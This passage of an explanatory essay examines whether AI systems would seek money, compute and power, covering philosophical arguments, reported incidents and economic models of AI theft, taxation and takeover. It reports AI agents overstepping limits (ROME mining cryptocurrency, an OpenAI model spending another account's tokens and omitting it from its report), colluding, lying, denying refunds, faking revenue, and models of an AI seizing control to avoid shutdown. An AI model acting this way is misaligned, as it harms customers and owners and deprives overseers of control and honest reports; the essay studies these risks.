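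Tarsney also separates gaining power from taking it away from others. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they would all defer if anyone suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off for it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. An AI and a town that need the same electricity are in that position, but an AI that only wants to read old mathematics papers may not be.

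### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Even if money would help an AI, it may not be worth the effort of getting it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that resources would be useful to the claim that an AI would probably pursue them. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

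A superintelligence might be able to get rich with almost no effort, but Gallow argues that this doesn't show its costs would be low. A cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the AI's desires. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument about low-cost spacecraft. A launch would take little energy and material, but an AI that disliked disturbing other planets would have a strong reason not to launch. Bostrom can't rule out such an AI if, as he argues, a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

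Gallow then asks which choices an AI would tend to make if we drew its desires at random. He finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

This result is compatible with Tarsney's, although the two seem to conflict. Tarsney shows that an agent would prefer more power if it gave up nothing to get it. Gallow asks what an agent would do when each choice also has other consequences it might like or dislike. Nearly every AI would accept a free $40 million, but that doesn't mean it would spend a year earning the money or rob a bank for it.

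Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and fewer still would want to rule the world. To show that AI threatens humanity, we would need to show that many AIs would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering people. Thorstad argues that neither Turner and colleagues' theorems nor more informal arguments establish this.

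In one of his objections, Thorstad supposes that engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that an agent would tend to go there and stay. So either engineers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or we can learn little about what an AI will do by counting states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then we can't use the number of states on each side to predict whether the agent will avoid shutdown either.

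He also doubts that random shuffling tells us much about actual AIs. Suppose he gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, because his upbringing shaped his values, as training shapes an AI's. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it said no and gave moral reasons. That is some evidence that it understands the limits of an instruction, though an answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what an AI would do with real money and tools.

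Tarsney accepts that he hasn't shown that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. But he writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The chance could be much lower if training reliably produces AIs with Thorstad's attitude to bank robbery, and that question can't be settled by either side's mathematics.

### An AI with many values

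Arguments that an AI would gather resources usually describe an AI with one goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) thinks intelligence doesn't work this way. People have many values, which come into play in different situations and often conflict. A person who wants to lose weight eats freely when hungry and remembers that goal when less hungry. Heylighen sees this inconsistency as a strength, because each value keeps the others from going to extremes.

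Heylighen argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing. If you ask one to design a paperclip factory, it looks for steps that seem plausible by ordinary standards, including moral ones, rather than testing every conceivable step for how many paperclips it would produce. He therefore expects that it would never suggest using human bodies as raw material, even if this were technically possible.

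He also argues that an AI that really maximised a single quantity could never finish planning. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, then the ways of dealing with each, then how those measures interfere with one another. There would be more combinations than any physically possible computer could examine.

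*Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that having many values doesn't make an AI more moderate. The AI it describes cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". Some of these wants have no natural limit, and more resources would help to satisfy them. On this view, an AI is dangerous to people if some of its wants are open-ended and none is best served by people being alive and free.

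So what an AI values matters more than how many values it has. An AI with a thousand open-ended wants and no concern for people is as dangerous as an AI with one. If it also has a single strong objection to stealing, people's property may be fairly safe from it. In the square-root example, if taking the people's 21 units used up no resources, the AI's output would rise from 10 to 11, so it would leave the units alone only if it minded the theft more than it valued one extra unit of output.

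Heylighen's argument about planning is less convincing. An AI doesn't need to find the best possible plan, or list every obstacle, to notice that more money would help. Companies pursue profit without listing every threat to it. The limits he describes might well stop an AI from carrying out a perfect plan to control the world, but an imperfect plan to get richer is much easier to carry out.

### Telling an AI to make money

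People may build AIs to make money. Besides looking at convergent instrumental goals, Bostrom mentions other ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. We can also ask who will build it and what they will want from it. If the designers succeed in giving it a goal, it will pursue that goal, and the more intelligent it is, the more resourceful it will be. Many of the people who build or buy AI systems want to make money with them.

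Suppose an investment firm tells its AI to make as much money as it can. Making money is then the AI's task, so we don't have to show that money is useful for some other purpose. It also doesn't matter what an AI with random desires would do, since the firm chose this one's goal. The AI would have this motive even if it were aligned and less than superintelligent, and training it to follow instructions more faithfully would make it work harder to make money.

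Thorstad's point about the bank still applies. A good salesperson can try to sell as much as possible and still refuse to cheat customers. Whether the AI shows the same restraint depends on what else it has learned and whether the firm rewards it for holding back.

Training could also go slightly wrong, as with the Riemann AI, and teach the AI to value money for its own sake. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and also picked up the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Money, like a key, is useful mainly for getting something else. Thorstad thinks that more capable systems are much less likely to confuse the two, and points out that any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. But if the firm rewards its AI only for the size of an account, training never shows the AI that money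 is for anything else.

The AI's reward may not even match the money it makes. Thorstad mentions another agent, which was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded when few looked dry. It put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry ones. An AI rewarded for reported profits could similarly learn to hide losses instead of avoiding them. Heylighen doubts that AIs have dangerous goals of their own, but he also warns against imposing a single measure of success on them. He argues that the harder an AI has to push up one number, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes.

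An owner can bound the goal by rewording the instruction. "Earn $40 million and then stop" gives the AI no reason to earn another dollar once it is sure it has the money. The owner could also set a deadline, forbid borrowing or limit the AI to certain markets. But each limit may reduce the owner's profit, and a firm whose competitors set no limits will be tempted to relax its own. A company with shareholders also seldom has a fixed sum in mind, unlike a person who wants only enough to retire on.

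## Do today's AI systems seek money or compute on their own?

Developers have reported a few cases of AI systems going after money or compute that nobody told them to get, which is more worrying than an AI following a firm's instructions to make money. Researchers have also put many models in charge of simulated businesses to see what they would do for a profit. There is fairly good evidence that some systems will take resources without permission to finish a task, and that the best ones can make money in a simulated business. But there is almost no evidence that any system accumulates money or compute without limit for its own purposes.

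### Mining on the training computers

In late 2025, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported on ROME, an AI agent it had trained mainly for software work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools, for example to run programs and edit files. Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the agent did in high-scoring attempts more likely.

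*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about the servers used to train ROME, an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns coins by doing calculations for a network. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the alarms kept coming back, and the times of the traffic matched episodes in the training logs when ROME was running code. The logs showed that ROME itself had started the steps that caused the traffic.

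ROME had used the graphics chips that the team had set aside for its training, which took compute away from the training and raised its cost. No task included an instruction to mine, and none required it. The developers' account gives no amount and doesn't identify who would have received the coins.

ROME may have mined cryptocurrency because money is useful for almost anything, as the theory of instrumental convergence would suggest. Mining is about the most direct way for a program to turn chips into money. But the mining would be instrumental only if the coins helped with something ROME was trying to do, and its tasks were things like repairing faulty code. The developers don't report that it spent, or tried to spend, any coins.

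The mining could also be a by-product of trial and error. Suppose that in one attempt out of a thousand, an agent repairs the faulty code but also starts a mining program. It might do so perhaps because it has seen such programs in code from the internet. If the scoring program checks only the repair, the attempt gets full marks. Training may then make everything in the attempt slightly more likely, including the mining. The agent could therefore pick up a habit of mining without having a use for the coins.

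The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning, a phrase that fits either explanation. They also found no clear pattern in when the alarms occurred. ROME would probably have mined more and more as training went on if it had learned to value coins, or if training had repeatedly and mistakenly rewarded it for mining. The lack of a pattern is therefore weak evidence that it may just have been trying things out. Records of where the coins went would be better evidence.

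How well the remedy works depends on why ROME mined cryptocurrency. The developers built ordinary-looking tasks containing security traps and trained ROME on examples of an agent avoiding them. That should work well against a bad habit. It would be less reliable against an agent that had a use for the money, because that agent would still have a reason to mine whenever it expected to get away with it.

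### A fee the model couldn't pay

On 26 June 2026, a model at OpenAI needed a small amount of cryptocurrency for a task and used someone else's. OpenAI had asked it to update a trading app and get the code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Putting a program on Sepolia requires a fee, as it does on Ethereum, but Sepolia's tokens have no value outside testing. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* identifies the model as a GPT-5.6 Sol model in internal training. It quotes OpenAI's incident report, in which OpenAI said it had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from an account the model found by itself.

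The model first tried to get free test tokens from developer services. When that failed, it looked for accounts it could use, found one with enough tokens, paid the fee and finished the job. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the spending only on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's logged reasoning about whether using the funds would be ethical. The model then reasoned that the account's key was public, so anybody could take the tokens, that they were "effectively abandoned", and that they were worthless anyway. Its final report didn't mention that it had used the account.

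The account holder lost tokens that nobody could have sold, so the loss was less serious than headlines about robbing and stealing suggest. OpenAI was more concerned about the model's reasoning, because the model had relied on its own judgment about likely harm instead of the account holder's permission. That concern seems right. The model's first reason, that the tokens were worthless, wouldn't apply to real money, but its other reason, that anybody could have taken them, would apply just as well to a real account with a leaked password. Nobody knows what the model would have done if the tokens had been worth $50.

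It is harder to tell why the agent didn't disclose what it had done. Engadget writes that the agent hid its actions, and the model's reasoning did treat the choice as ethically questionable. But the reasoning that Protos quotes contains no plan to conceal anything, and the model may not have mentioned the tokens because it had just concluded that they didn't matter. Either way, OpenAI didn't find out for three months.

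The instructions had also left a gap. According to Protos, they allowed the model to put new programs on the network if it couldn't find suitable existing ones. Doing so required a fee, and the model had no money. It could have reported that it couldn't pay, as an employee normally would, but it treated the missing money as another technical problem to solve.

This is good evidence that a model will sometimes take what it needs to finish a task, but not that it will accumulate resources beyond that. The model had a bounded goal, and none of these accounts mentions it collecting more tokens than the fee required.

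It's hard to say how common this is. Grigera Naón counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list of misaligned behaviour, including unauthorised access to data and unauthorised changes to business systems. To estimate a rate, we would also need to know how many runs OpenAI checked and how many of those gave the model a reason to take something.

### Models that run a business

Researchers can learn more by putting many models in the same situation. Several groups have had models run a small business, partly because the bank balance is an easy way to score them.

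In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods, sets prices and answers emails. Early models sometimes failed badly. In one run reported in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku said that goods worth $272.50 had never arrived and gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50, including $30,500 for the destruction of the model's business.

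Newer models do much better. The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives a model $500 and a simulated year, and scores only the final bank balance. The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 ranked first in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87 over five runs.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, where several models sell in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a round that July, the models began to coordinate their prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, according to TechFeed, ahead of Claude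 Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Another model, Claude Fable 5, tried to gain control over a competitor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's plan to make the competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. The model also lied to a supplier, claiming that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

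Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 models on a similar task, some alone and some in a market of four. They asked the agents to maximise profits but gave no instructions about cutting corners. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes agents that denied customers refunds, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and colluded with competitors. Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another selling below the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war".

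In every one of these tests, somebody had told the models to make as much money as they could, so the results show what they will do to follow that instruction, not whether they love money. The results are evidence about the danger from owners who give an AI a profit target, and much weaker evidence about the danger from an AI that wants money for a goal of its own.

*CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulates an economy of coffee businesses, supports this reading. In one experiment, two AI-run roasters each had a revenue target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran the first roaster and proposed that the two sell coffee to each other at inflated prices, such as $800 a kilogram. If each sells the other one kilogram at that price, both report another $800 of revenue but end up with the same amount of money and coffee as before. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the other roaster, the two made such trades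 in all three runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed in most runs, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, although it had the same target.

Two copies of GPT-6 Astra did the same with a profit target, under accounting rules that valued unsold coffee at the price the firm had paid for it. Suppose each roaster's coffee cost $20 a kilogram. Each sells a kilogram to the other for $800 and books a profit of $780, while the kilogram it buys stays on its books at $800. Because the payments cancel out, the trade does nothing for an agent that wants money, but it greatly helps one that wants to hit its assigned target. The refusals by Claude Sonnet 5.5 show that a demanding target doesn't lead every model to cheat.

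### When the business is losing money

An AI agent that behaves well while its business is profitable may behave badly when it runs out of cash. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the AI conference NeurIPS, examines this situation in 58 experimental runs across three phases. In the first phase, AI agents run small businesses that supply one another, and ordinary coordination failures can cause a business to lose money. The second examines which tools a struggling agent uses to recover the money. In the third, agents that operate a web browser face a simulated checkout whose design hides that the purchase is illicit, and the researchers record how readily the agents complete it.

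Many of the businesses went bankrupt. Hollbeck and colleagues report that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them, and that the agent's attempts to relieve the pressure are often harmful, including activity on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet with many illegal markets. In December 2026, they repeated the tests with 16 newer models. Two of these had been altered to stop refusing harmful requests, so a bad choice by either tells us little about models as companies release them.

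The researchers chose which tools the agents could use, so these experiments are a good test of whether an agent resists a harmful option in front of it, but a weaker test of whether it would look for one. The three phases also isolate different weaknesses. An agent may buy something illicit because the checkout page hides what it is, and better information might prevent that. Better information would not stop an agent that knowingly makes the purchase to save its business.

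The results of all the simulations could also be skewed if models suspect they are being tested. A model may treat a cartel as a clever move in a game, and so look worse than it would in a real shop. It may also behave better than it would in a real shop because it expects somebody to read the logs.

### Could an AI pay its own way?

Real shops have been harder for AI systems than simulated ones. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic instructed Claude to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. It priced goods badly, gave excessive discounts and imagined business conversations with people who didn't exist. Anthropic's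 staff also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

The shopkeeper's main fault was being too eager to please its customers. An AI with a strong drive to accumulate money would presumably have been harder to talk into discounts.

A second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, went better. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* credits much of the improvement to checklists and better tools, which got the AI to look up its costs before quoting a price. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss, called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. The boss cut discounts by 80% and halved the number of free items, but it also tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The shopkeeper and its boss sometimes messaged each other all night about eternal transcendence.

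By 2026, Andon Labs had AI agents running a real shop and a real café. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers. In the shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay whether or not Luna makes a profit. An agent can evidently find and hire people for work it can't do itself, but it's unclear whether it could cover their wages from its own earnings.

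The best models can also manage a business more complicated than a vending machine, at least in simulation. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated company over a long period. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all finished their best runs with more cash than they started with, though this doesn't show how well they did on average. They used quite different strategies, and the strongest agents wrote their own analysis programs. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, used records of who kept paying to estimate which customers were likely to leave.

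How much compute could such earnings buy? Claude Opus 5's average profit in Vending-Bench 2 was

$11,181.87 − $500 = $10,681.87.

According to TechFeed, a run is 60 to 100 million tokens long. That would cost $600 to $1,000 at $10 per million tokens, the convenient price used for the Riemann AI. If the profit were real, it would cover the cost of the run's tokens at least ten times over. It would also be enough to rent one H100 chip at $2.50 an hour for about 178 days. The Riemann AI, which spends $100,000 a day, would spend it in just over two and a half hours.

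So a model that did as well in a real market as in this simulated one could pay for itself, but only on a small scale. Running a thousand copies wouldn't necessarily multiply its income, because a street has room for only so many vending machines.

Earning money is only one of the abilities an independent AI would need. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. Such an agent would have to earn money, keep control of it, rent computers with it and keep itself running on them. If it could do all this, its survival would no longer depend on any one user. The paper treats this as an emerging prospect. It notes that people already use OpenClaw, an agent program that can work for long periods with little supervision, for trading and automated freelance work.

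The vending tests measure only how well a model earns money. The researchers supply the starting cash, the bank account and the computer the model runs on. The model never has to persuade a bank to take it as a customer or find another computer if its host switches it off, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it could do either unaided. Who may legally hold an AI's earnings is a separate question, and many agents could use an account in their owner's name.

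### Looking for accumulation

One way to test whether an AI wants ever more money or compute is to see whether it stops acquiring them once it has enough for its task. Suppose a company gives an agent a task that costs $100 and lets it earn the money. If the agent earns $100, pays for the task and stops, it has treated money as a means to a limited goal. If it keeps earning, or quietly moves money where the company can't reach it, that would be a warning sign. The same behavior across many unrelated tasks would be stronger evidence, since the theory of instrumental convergence predicts it.

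None of the cases here looks like that. The OpenAI model took tokens to pay a fee. ROME comes closer, because it used compute that its tasks didn't require, but there is no sign that it saved or used the proceeds. Claude Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies looks more like power-seeking, as Andon Labs describes it, but the model had orders to maximise its balance, and the plan was a way to do that.

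Some evidence suggests that today's AI systems don't always act as if they have a use for more money. In *CEO-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became more passive once it had built up a cash reserve. The older Claude Opus 4.7 decided early to spend less and wait. However, this excessive caution may just be poor management.

In Soltes and Jung's experiments, the agents had to pay a fee for every token, on top of $2 a day in operating costs. Compute was an expense that reduced their profit, so they responded by thinking less. Their logs show them going from careful decisions about refunds to dismissing most requests, often without reading them properly. Customers were worse off because the agents were saving compute, whereas the usual worry is that AIs will harm people by trying to get more of it.

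The lack of evidence that AI systems accumulate resources is only mildly reassuring, since the tests were not designed to detect this. Whatever its goals, an agent has no reason to hoard money it can't use later. In the tests, researchers record the agent's balance at the end of a simulated year, and the agent never gets to spend what it saved. Most real tasks are also short.

One experiment does give agents a reason to want money for later. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), models invest in internet memes over many rounds, and each learns that it can stay in the market only if it meets a financial target. Some of the memes are harmful, and the models recognise this but still choose them when they expect a good return. The main cause was the rule that removes an agent for missing its target. The size of the reward and threatening language in the instructions mattered less.

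Money is a means of staying in the game here, so the result is closer to the theory than anything in the vending tests. The researchers, not the models, created the link between money and survival, but an agent that had to pay for its own servers would face much the same rule in real life. Penalties did little to help. After moderators removed a harmful meme, the models kept choosing harmful ones at a high rate in the following rounds, even though ethical agents earned more overall in competitive markets.

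## Would it pay for what it needs or take it?

The AI agents in these experiments had to earn their money because researchers enforced the rules of the market. A superintelligence might be able to break such rules and escape punishment. It could then either buy or take chips, electricity and land.

Economists have modelled this choice for an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Their models suggest it would pay as long as people could punish theft, or could make something it wanted and couldn't get by force. Once it no longer needed people's work, it would have little reason to pay them, and might do better by taking their land as well.

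### The strongest takes what it wants

In most economic models, people get things by trading. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which they get things by force. People are ranked by strength, and the stronger can take whatever the weaker hold. Taking things uses up no resources, and the weak can't team up. Suppose three people want houses. The strongest moves into the house she likes best, the next strongest picks from the other two, and the weakest gets the one that remains. Nobody can then get a house they like better, because they would have to take it from somebody stronger.

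How much the weak get depends on how much the strong can use. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that everyone can consume only a limited amount, and point out that the strongest would otherwise get everything. The assumption is reasonable for houses and food, but an AI may have no such limit.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) puts an AI into this jungle. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, the only stable outcome is that it takes all the resources. The Riemann AI could use more resources only until it found its proof, and people could then keep whatever it hadn't taken.

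A new AI wouldn't start out strong, so Gans also considers the resources it would need to gain power. The AI spends resources to become stronger, takes more from people who are now weaker than it is, and uses those to become stronger still. It ends up with everything if each step brings in more than it uses and the AI always has enough for the next one. Suppose it takes 3 units to overpower a village that holds 10, and 40 units to overpower a city that holds 200. Both attacks bring in more than they use, but an AI that starts with 3 units has only 10 after robbing the village. It can't attack the city until it gets another 30 elsewhere.

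An AI could earn its first resources. Gans notes that an AI with no power must get them without force, and that philosophers usually imagine it persuading people or trading services. So honest trade by a weak AI doesn't show that it would keep trading once it could take what it needs. The Riemann AI might write good software for its customers for years while saving for the means to rob them.

### Why an AI might choose to stay weak

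Gans also gives a reason why an AI might never take this path. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals. To become powerful, the Riemann AI would have to switch on an AI whose goal was to gain power. The new AI would soon be stronger than its maker and would want its maker's resources. The Riemann AI would then lose its computing time and never finish the proof, so it would choose not to switch the new AI on. It would still create research AIs, because they would gain no power and it could withhold resources from them.

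Gans doubts that instructing the power-seeking AI to hand over everything it took would work. The new AI could never be certain that it had gathered enough power or that its maker no longer needed it, so it would keep itself running and go on gathering power, using resources that its maker wanted for mathematics.

Gans concludes that an AI that needs money would get resources only through voluntary trade, and that people therefore couldn't end up worse off. But an AI that only trades can still make people worse off by outbidding households for electricity.

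The first claim depends on whether an AI can become powerful without its goals changing. Gans leaves this open, and accepts that the danger returns if it can. LawAI's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* makes a related argument about self-improvement in general. Its author, who posts as petersalib, responded to the objection that an AI could simply rewrite itself. He replied that the rewritten AI might not share the old one's goals, just as a separate successor might not.

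That seems right for deep changes to an AI's program. But the Riemann AI could also get stronger by running the same program on a thousand times as many chips, or by buying drones, and neither would change its goals. Even if it refused to build a stronger successor, the company that made it might build one anyway. Gans himself thinks in *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018) that the greater risk may be a person who sets out to build a power-seeking AI and succeeds.

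### When people can punish theft

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, starts from a harder case than Gans does. He assumes that an AI would be strong enough to control any helpers it created. He then asks what could still stop it from robbing people, as he weakens their position step by step.

Thompson's AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can do nothing or punish it, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal and go unpunished. Buying is its second choice, and stealing and being punished is its last.

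The AI's decision therefore depends on whether people would actually punish it. They will if the theft hurts them more than carrying out the punishment would. Suppose the AI could steal zinc worth $1 million. If it would cost $300,000 to recover the zinc and punish the AI, people would do it, so the AI buys the zinc. If it would cost $3 million, people would rather accept the loss, and the AI steals the zinc because it can predict this.

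People might therefore have to live with small thefts by AIs, much as, in Thompson's comparison, societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. But the theft in this model happens only once. If an AI could steal $1 million every month, spending $3 million to stop it would be well worth it.

The model also assumes that people notice every theft, but OpenAI took three months to discover that its AI model had spent someone else's test tokens. Suppose an AI gains 100 from an unpunished theft and 60 from buying, and loses 100 if people catch it. It then does better on average by stealing whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in five. If the AI became so good at hiding that the chance fell to one in twenty, people would need a penalty of more than 700 to deter it, and there may be no such penalty because an AI can't lose more than it has.

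As long as people can detect and punish theft, an AI with something to lose has a reason to pay for what it needs, even if it doesn't care about them at all.

### When people can only leave

If the AI is too strong for any government to punish, stealing is always better for it than buying, so it never buys zinc. But if several equally strong AIs each controlled a different area, people might still keep some of what they produce, because people could move part of their production to an area where the AI took less. To prevent this, the local AI might take only part of their zinc each year, which Thompson calls skimming.

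This protects people only as far as they can take their livelihood with them. An engineer can do the same work in another country, but the owner of a zinc mine can't move the mine. The rancher from the desert could flee with her savings, but the AI would still have her land.

The AIs might also agree not to compete. In Andon Labs' business simulations, models told to maximise profit often formed cartels. AIs that ruled neighbouring areas could likewise agree to take the same large share everywhere, or to turn refugees away.

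### When one AI rules everyone

Thompson next considers a single AI that nobody can escape. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure position benefits when his subjects are productive. A bandit who won't return to a village takes all its grain, but a ruler who expects to be there next year leaves enough for the villagers to eat and sow. Thompson calls this limited taking "taxation", although the people taxed get nothing in return.

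Three amounts determine whether the AI taxes people or takes everything:

- S is what it gets by seizing everything at once.
- T is what it gets each period by taxing.
- s is what it gets each period after a seizure, when people have little left to work with and little reason to work.

S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. Let γ again be the discount factor, which is higher for a more patient AI. If the AI taxes people forever, its total gain is

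T + γT + γ²T + … = T/(1 − γ).

If it seizes everything in the first period and takes what little there is afterwards, it gets

S + γs + γ²s + … = S + γs/(1 − γ).

Taxing is at least as good when

T/(1 − γ) ≥ S + γs/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the threshold discount factor is 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 300 from taxing and 145 from seizing, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.5, it gets 60 from taxing and 105 from seizing, so it seizes everything.

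The same condition applies when people can flee to a rival AI, where T is what the AI gets by skimming and s is what it gets after people have moved away. Competition between AIs lets people who stay keep more, but it also raises the threshold, because an AI that earns less from people each year has less to lose by robbing them. If a lenient neighbour forces the local AI to cut its share from 30 to 15, for example, the threshold rises from 0.74 to about 0.89.

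In both situations the AI pays nobody. Thompson assumes that it would gain less by buying zinc than by taking it, even if it could take only a small amount because people had fled or stopped working. People survive, but they give up part of their output for nothing.

Survival could also be very unpleasant. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and argues that a patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this raised what it could extract from them over time. This incentive gives some protection against pointless cruelty. But the AI would have no reason to feed someone who was too old or ill to work, unless neglecting them made others work less.

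Thompson suggests that the AI might even limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax rate, because people produce more when they're sure of keeping some of what they make. But nobody could enforce that commitment against an all-powerful AI, so it would last only as long as the AI would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

### Is a patient AI safer?

In this model, a patient AI treats people better than an impatient one. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could make backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. Some AI safety researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, because such an AI would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would take everything at once.

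Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds that patience makes an AI more dangerous. Each period in his model, the AI earns a fixed reward and faces a fixed risk that people will shut it down. It can end that risk by taking control from people. This always works, but the AI loses that period's reward and possibly something more.

Suppose the reward is 1 unit per period and the risk of shutdown is 1% per period. If the AI would lose only its current reward by taking control, it does so when its discount factor is above about 0.91. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 values obedience at about 50 units and control at 99, so it would give up as much as about 49 more units to take control. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 wouldn't take control even if the risk of shutdown were 50% per period, because it would rather have its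 reward now.

Thompson and Saklakov can both be right, because patience gives an AI more reason to take control from people, but also more reason to keep them productive once it has control. Preventing a takeover seems more important, since an AI that never gains control can't tax or rob people. That supports building short-sighted AIs. But an AI might gain control without seeking it, for example if governments gradually handed it their power grids and armies, and then Thompson's warning would fully apply.

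Fast growth could also make a patient AI behave like an impatient one. Suppose automated factories double in number every year, as in one of Binder's estimates. If the AI seizes 100 units and invests them in factories, it has 200 a year later. It will therefore give up a unit next year to get half a unit now, however much it cares about the distant future. This has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.5, at which the AI in the example takes everything. It would tax people only if its investments grew by less than about 36% a year, assuming that people's own output doesn't grow along with the factories. Once growth slowed, taxing might again be better for the AI, but by then people would have lost what they owned.

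### Payment in advance

An AI might also have no long-term stake in people, for example if many AIs claim the same zinc mine and none expects to hold it next year. Thompson's last model covers this situation, in which the AI gets only one chance to take anything. The model is based on Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

People decide how much zinc to produce before the AI decides whether to pay for it or steal it. If they produce a lot, the AI will steal it, so they produce only as much as they need themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can then get what it needs elsewhere, or pay them now for zinc that they will produce later.

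Let E be what buying zinc is worth to the AI, and I what it gets by ignoring people. Because the zinc arrives some time after the payment, the AI values the deal at βE, where β is its discount factor for that delay. It pays in advance if βE is at least I, which means that

β ≥ I/E.

If E is 50 and I is 40, the AI pays when β is at least 0.8. People then deliver the zinc, because the AI would take what little they had if they broke their promise.

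Thompson presents an AI with no stake in people's future as the bleakest of his situations, but if the AI is patient enough, the payoffs in his models are better for people here than under a single ruler. The ruler taxes them and gives nothing back, whereas this AI pays the full price. Much of the difference comes from Thompson's assumption that buying is the AI's second-best option here, but its worst when it rules people or competes for them. So the model shows that payment is possible between very unequal parties, but not that people should hope for such an AI.

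If the AI paid miners in machinery, it could wait for the zinc and then take the zinc and the machinery. The miners would be safer accepting something it couldn't take back, such as meals or surgery.

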